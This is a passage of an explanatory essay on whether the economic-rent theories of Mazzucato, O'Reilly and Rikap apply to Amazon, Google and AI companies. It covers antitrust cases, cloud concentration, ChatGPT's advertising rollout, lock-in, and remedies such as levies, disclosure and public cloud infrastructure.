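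The judge has not yet ruled on whether Amazon broke the law. Amazon asked the judge in October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides have filed their final pretrial answers and that a judge in Seattle will hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. The two sides disagree about whether to keep that date, because delays to a separate California trial could affect the schedule, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

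Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* describes another lawsuit, in which the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon secretly manipulated its advertising prices and overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion. If this is true, Amazon collected money that would not show up in a comparison of paid and organic results. For example, if the marketplace charged the maker of kettle A £200 for a place that would have cost £164 in an honest auction, every kettle would still appear in the same position.

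The case against Google has gone further. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising, through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He found that Google could raise advertising prices without meaningful pressure from competitors. He also cited a 2020 Google study showing that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. That is close to what Strauss and colleagues mean by dominance. But Mehta based Google's liability on its contracts, and did not rule that it had broken the law by putting advertisements above better organic results.

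In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could help a new search engine that has too few users to learn from. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the next month.

### Publishing the operating metrics

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato want regulators to require regular disclosure of operating metrics for any product with more than 100 million monthly users. These are the internal figures a platform uses to run its service, such as the share of clicks that go to advertisements. According to Cambridge University Press, the disclosures would also cover how the platform turns attention into money. Rock and colleagues had data on only the three most-clicked products in each search, whereas Amazon can count every click.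 If Amazon published data on how advertising, relevance and repeat visits changed together, outsiders could start to answer Linden's question about whether shoppers eventually leave.

Disclosing the details of a ranking formula can help people game the rankings, which is a common objection to disclosure. A seller who knew exactly how much weight Amazon gave to reviews could work out how many fake ones to buy. That is a good reason to keep the formula's details secret, but most overall totals don't carry the same risk. Knowing that a third of all clicks went to advertisements wouldn't help anyone raise a product's ranking. The platform might also game the totals, for example by counting "featured" products as organic results, so regulators would have to define what counts as an advertisement.

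## Does the argument carry over to AI companies?

Mazzucato has applied her argument to AI mostly in short essays, and mostly as a warning about what could happen. The fullest version is *Resisting digital feudalism*, a February 2025 essay carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles. She begins by arguing that even if AI cost nothing to build, anyone who wanted to run it would need the cloud services of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power from their data centres.

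She also thinks these companies use their rents to hire experts away from public institutions, so governments lose the people they would need to regulate AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University figure consistent with this claim, that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. But industry could have reached that share without any rent, if building a notable model cost more than a university could afford.

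She also worries that AI services will treat users' attention the way the platforms do. They might charge small businesses for a basic listing, or charge users for privacy, safety or freedom from advertising. She complains that outsiders would struggle to see this, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the sources of their training data, the harm their products do and how much money they make from targeted advertising.

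Mazzucato does not discuss AI in her own summary of her 2026 book, *The Common Good Economy*. The closest she comes is praising Barcelona, which treated the city's data as a shared resource and gave residents cryptographic tools to control who could use theirs. A reviewer for The Tablet connects the book to AI, writing that billions of people unwittingly feed AI with their data and see none of the financial rewards.

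### Where the rent could come from

These warnings cover several kinds of income, and different people would pay each one.

| Possible source of rent | Who would pay | Who would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing and chips | AI developers and their customers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia |
| Training content taken without payment | Writers, artists, programmers and publishers | AI developers |
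| Control over the answer | Advertisers, sellers and users who get worse answers | The chatbot's owner |
| Lock-in | Customers who cannot afford to switch | Cloud companies and AI developers |

The evidence of concentration is strongest for the cloud. In *Governing AI for the public interest* (The Jordan Times, 2025), Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, write that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67% of the market. They call computing power the main bottleneck in AI development.

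A large market share does not prove that a company collects rent, because part of what developers pay covers the ordinary cost of building and running data centres. But while chips are scarce, developers bid against each other for them, like Ricardo's tenant farmers, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the scarcest asset. Suppose a developer pays a cloud company £100 million for computing that would cost £60 million if chips were plentiful. If Nvidia's high prices account for £30 million of the £40 million difference, Nvidia collects three-quarters of the rent, even though the developer pays the cloud company. Mazzucato and Valletti don't estimate this split.

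Mazzucato's accusation about training content is more direct. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) write that developers made "unfettered use" of copyrighted text, audio and images to train their models. Mazzucato and Gernone expect AI services to keep more of the value and pass less to the artists they rely on. For example, someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an article may never visit the publisher's website.

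By Mazzucato's definition, some of the resulting income looks like rent, but it is very hard to say how much. LPE Project, a forum for scholars of law and political economy, published the argument that the models would be worthless without the public's data. That is true, but they would also be worthless without chips, electricity or engineers. If each supplier claimed all the revenue that would disappear without its contribution, the claims would add up to several times the actual revenue. But a developer could probably remove any single book from the training data without users noticing. A payment based on what one more book adds would be close to nothing, as with the marginalists' glass of water, and most writers would reasonably consider that unfair.

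The case for lock-in is mostly a description of how the cloud works. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap, a colleague of Mazzucato's at University College London, compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technologies. Even Netflix rents some ready-made software instead of writing it all, and companies that rent software this way never get the code. If an online shop had to spend £60,000 rewriting its software to move to another cloud, and spread that cost over three years, its current supplier could charge almost £20,000 a year more than a rival without losing the customer.

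Lock-in is probably much weaker for chatbot users. They might lose their saved conversations if they left, but they can try the same question on a rival service in a few seconds.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In their 2023 paper on attention rents, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato noted that chatbots did not yet carry advertising, but they expected AI companies to seek monopoly rents. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers (Goldman 2026). Americans using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan would see them. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app.

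Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) describes the ad test as part of a push to diversify OpenAI's revenue before a possible stock market listing. PPC Land (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that the company would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

The first advertisements appeared on 9 February, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Ad Platform Launch in History* (2026), and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI opened a self-service system for advertisers in May. By the end of August, the rate had reached $1 billion a year and the advertisements were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

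Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's advertising revenue goals as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 goal looks out of reach. Even if the advertisements had earned money at the August rate from the start, they would have brought in only about $560 million by the end of that month. To reach the goal, OpenAI would then have needed to earn at an average rate of nearly $6 billion a year over the last four months of 2026. Amazon's advertising business earned almost twenty times as much in one quarter as ChatGPT's would earn in a year at the August rate.

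The forecast was right about advertising, though it was an easy one to make after Google and Facebook. It is much less clear that OpenAI is earning a monopoly rent. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the August rate works out at about $1 a year for each of them. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or just over 4%, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans. Serving the rest has to be paid for somehow, and a company that funds it with labelled advertisements isn't obviously taking more than it contributes.

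The timing also fits O'Reilly's history of the platforms poorly. In his account, Google and Amazon sold more prominent places once growth in internet use had slowed, but ChatGPT was still gaining users when its advertising began. Costs seem to explain the advertising better. Varoufakis (2026), the Greek economist and former finance minister, writes that the costs of large language models rise exponentially while subscription revenues rise roughly linearly. He thinks AI companies have responded by moving towards "cloud rents", his term for what big technology companies extract through services such as Amazon's website. If he is right, a developer might be tempted to show its users worse products long before it had a monopoly, though those users could still switch to a competitor.

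### An answer with no ranking behind it

Amazon shows advertised and organic results together, which allowed researchers to measure how far payment had moved products up the page. A chatbot can reply with a single recommendation. If someone asks for a good kettle and gets two sentences in favour of kettle A, there is no list to show that A would have come fourth if its maker hadn't paid. The user also sees fewer alternatives than an Amazon shopper, who can scroll down.

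For now, ChatGPT's answers can serve as a partial substitute. OpenAI says that it labels its advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let advertising influence what ChatGPT tells people. As long as that is true, researchers can compare the advertisements with the answers. If ChatGPT recommends kettle A and the advertisement underneath is for kettle E, they can record the difference. As on Amazon, this comparison would miss any money the maker of A paid for the advertising space just to keep E out.

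The comparison would fail if commercial interests affected the answer. This could happen even if a developer sold no recommendations, for example if it trained its model to prefer answers that lead to purchases. OpenAI has not said it will do this, but it does plan to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Amazon's "featured" products show how a company can blur the line between paid and unpaid results.

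Researchers could ask the free and paid versions of a chatbot the same question and compare the answers. But answers vary between attempts, and the two versions may use different models. It could take hundreds of attempts to distinguish a small commercial bias from chance, and a bias that affected both versions equally would not show up. The developer could run a much better test by giving a random group of users a model trained without any commercial data, then publishing how often that model recommended different products.

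### Losses and competition

Companies that merely collect tolls should not need to spend as much as these companies do. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) puts Big Tech's capital investment since the AI boom began at $1 trillion. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in.

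This is good evidence that the companies are taking a risk, but free cash flow cannot show whether they collect rent. It subtracts the full cost of a new data centre when the company pays for it, although the building may earn income for years, and it doesn't separate AI from the rest of the business. Alphabet could collect a large rent from search advertising, spend all of it on data centres and finish the year with less cash than it started with.

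Competition between models is stronger evidence against rent. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. A developer that charged far more than its costs would give customers a reason to switch to a rival or wait for a free model to catch up. Stratford's test is whether others can replicate an asset quickly and widely. By that test, a lead of a few months looks more like a source of Schumpeterian rent than of lasting rent.

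Cloud companies are less exposed to this competition. Someone who downloads a free model still needs a computer to run it on, and cheap models may increase the demand for computing. Competition could therefore eliminate the developers' rents while preserving or even raising those of the cloud companies.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models with much less computing power, and American technology shares briefly fell. In her essay the next month, Mazzucato asked whether more efficient methods could break the cloud companies' hold on AI, and said it was too early to tell. The cloud companies have kept investing heavily since then, so they evidently don't expect demand for their computers to collapse.

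Supporters of the theory can reply that rents come after consolidation. In O'Reilly's account, Google and Amazon also gave users a good deal for years, and AI developers may be accepting losses now to become gatekeepers later. That is plausible, but a theory that explains both losses and profits must still be testable. One fair test would come if weaker developers closed or merged. If the survivors still charged close to their costs because open-weight models had kept up, the forecast of rent would be wrong for models, regardless of whether cloud providers collected rents.

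### Rikap on control

Rikap focuses less on how much money the technology companies make than on what they control. She calls them intellectual monopolies, companies that use knowledge, data and narratives to extend their control of the economy. In the interview with Green European Journal, she says Nvidia has a chokepoint, which is control over one market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have several chokepoints and what she calls a panopticon, a view of the information passing through a whole network. This lets them plan and organise the work of companies they don't own.

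Part of her evidence is that the three produce around 90% of their research jointly with thousands of other organisations. That shows how much they depend on outside knowledge, but collaboration is common in science, and the figure doesn't show who controls the results. To establish that, one would need to know who chose the research questions and who owned the patents.

Her proposals also go beyond sharing profits. In Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026), she calls Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares, a reasonable compensatory measure. However, according to the summary in Bianet's *Yapay Zekâ İnsanlığın Bir Ürünüdür* (2026), a Turkish translation of the article, she argues that chief executives can keep power through shares with extra votes, and that start-ups would still depend on the cloud companies.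 She calls for international democratic control. According to a later Jacobin article (2026), she sees a "nationalist trap" in American public ownership.

If an American public fund owned half of OpenAI, Americans would benefit from half of any dividends, but writers in India or Nigeria whose work had helped to train the models would get nothing. OpenAI would still need to rent computers from cloud providers. Sanders's plan includes seats on the companies' boards, as LPE Project points out, so it would give the public some control over the developers, though not over the cloud providers.

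Mazzucato's position leaves more open. The reviewer of her 2026 book in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR 2026) notes that "reward sharing" could mean anything from a year-end bonus to full socialisation of ownership, and says she pays too little attention to the power that ownership confers. Rikap is clearer about that power, and her approach has the practical advantage of not having to divide a company's profit into earned and unearned parts. One doesn't have to decide what a cloud company deserves to find out whether a start-up can move to another cloud. But international democratic control would need a new institution, and governments would have to agree on what it should do.

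### Matching remedies to rents

Mazzucato wants governments to shape the market for AI before a few companies dominate it. In a September 2026 interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, she said that public and private partners should build the common good into their contracts from the start, so that governments do not have to repair the damage.

Early action makes most sense against lock-in, because customers have not yet built everything around one supplier. Mazzucato and Gernone contrast the internet, which left people free to build new things on the network, with the American telephone system, where AT&T persuaded regulators in 1955 to ban a device that reduced noise on the receiver. Mazzucato and Gernone call for "equitable design rules" without spelling them out. A right to move software and data between clouds would be an obvious candidate. If it cut the online shop's moving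 costs from £60,000 to £15,000, the most its supplier could overcharge would fall from £20,000 to £5,000 a year.

Mazzucato favours public infrastructure as a response to cloud rents. Her model is EuroStack, an initiative for a European system of cloud computing, chips, AI and data that would operate as a public good. Mazzucato and Valletti want Britain to build something similar, though not necessarily to replace everything Big Tech owns. A public cloud could lower prices without being very large if it had room for customers who wanted to leave a private one. Once it was full, the private companies could raise their prices again. If the public cloud had to buy the same chips, it wouldn't reduce Nvidia's share of the rent.

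A tax would suit training content better. Mazzucato and Valletti propose a windfall tax on AI platforms to fund open-source AI and public innovation. In July 2025, Mazzucato and Gernone suggested a levy on the gross revenues of the largest AI providers, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *AI Should Help Fund Creative Labor*. The head of the French AI developer Mistral has proposed a similar levy in Europe to pay for new content and support culture, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. A levy on revenue would avoid having to value each book, which is impossible. However, it would also fall on developers that had paid for their content or were losing money, so it would compensate creators better than it would target rent.

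Disclosure and compulsory audits would help most with control over the answer. OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust and relevance had "remained strong" as advertising spread, but gave no figures. Regulators could require it to publish those figures and how often it recommended its advertisers' products.

Mazzucato would also attach conditions to public money. She cites the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered about $53 billion to semiconductor companies, barred them from spending it on share buy-backs and required large projects to share profits above a certain level. Luigi Zingales, one of her interviewers for Chicago Booth Review, objected that she would rely on the same government that companies keep capturing. That is a serious problem for conditions that officials negotiate with one company at a time, but less so for a fixed-rate levy or a published price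 for public computing, because outsiders can check whether everyone pays the same.
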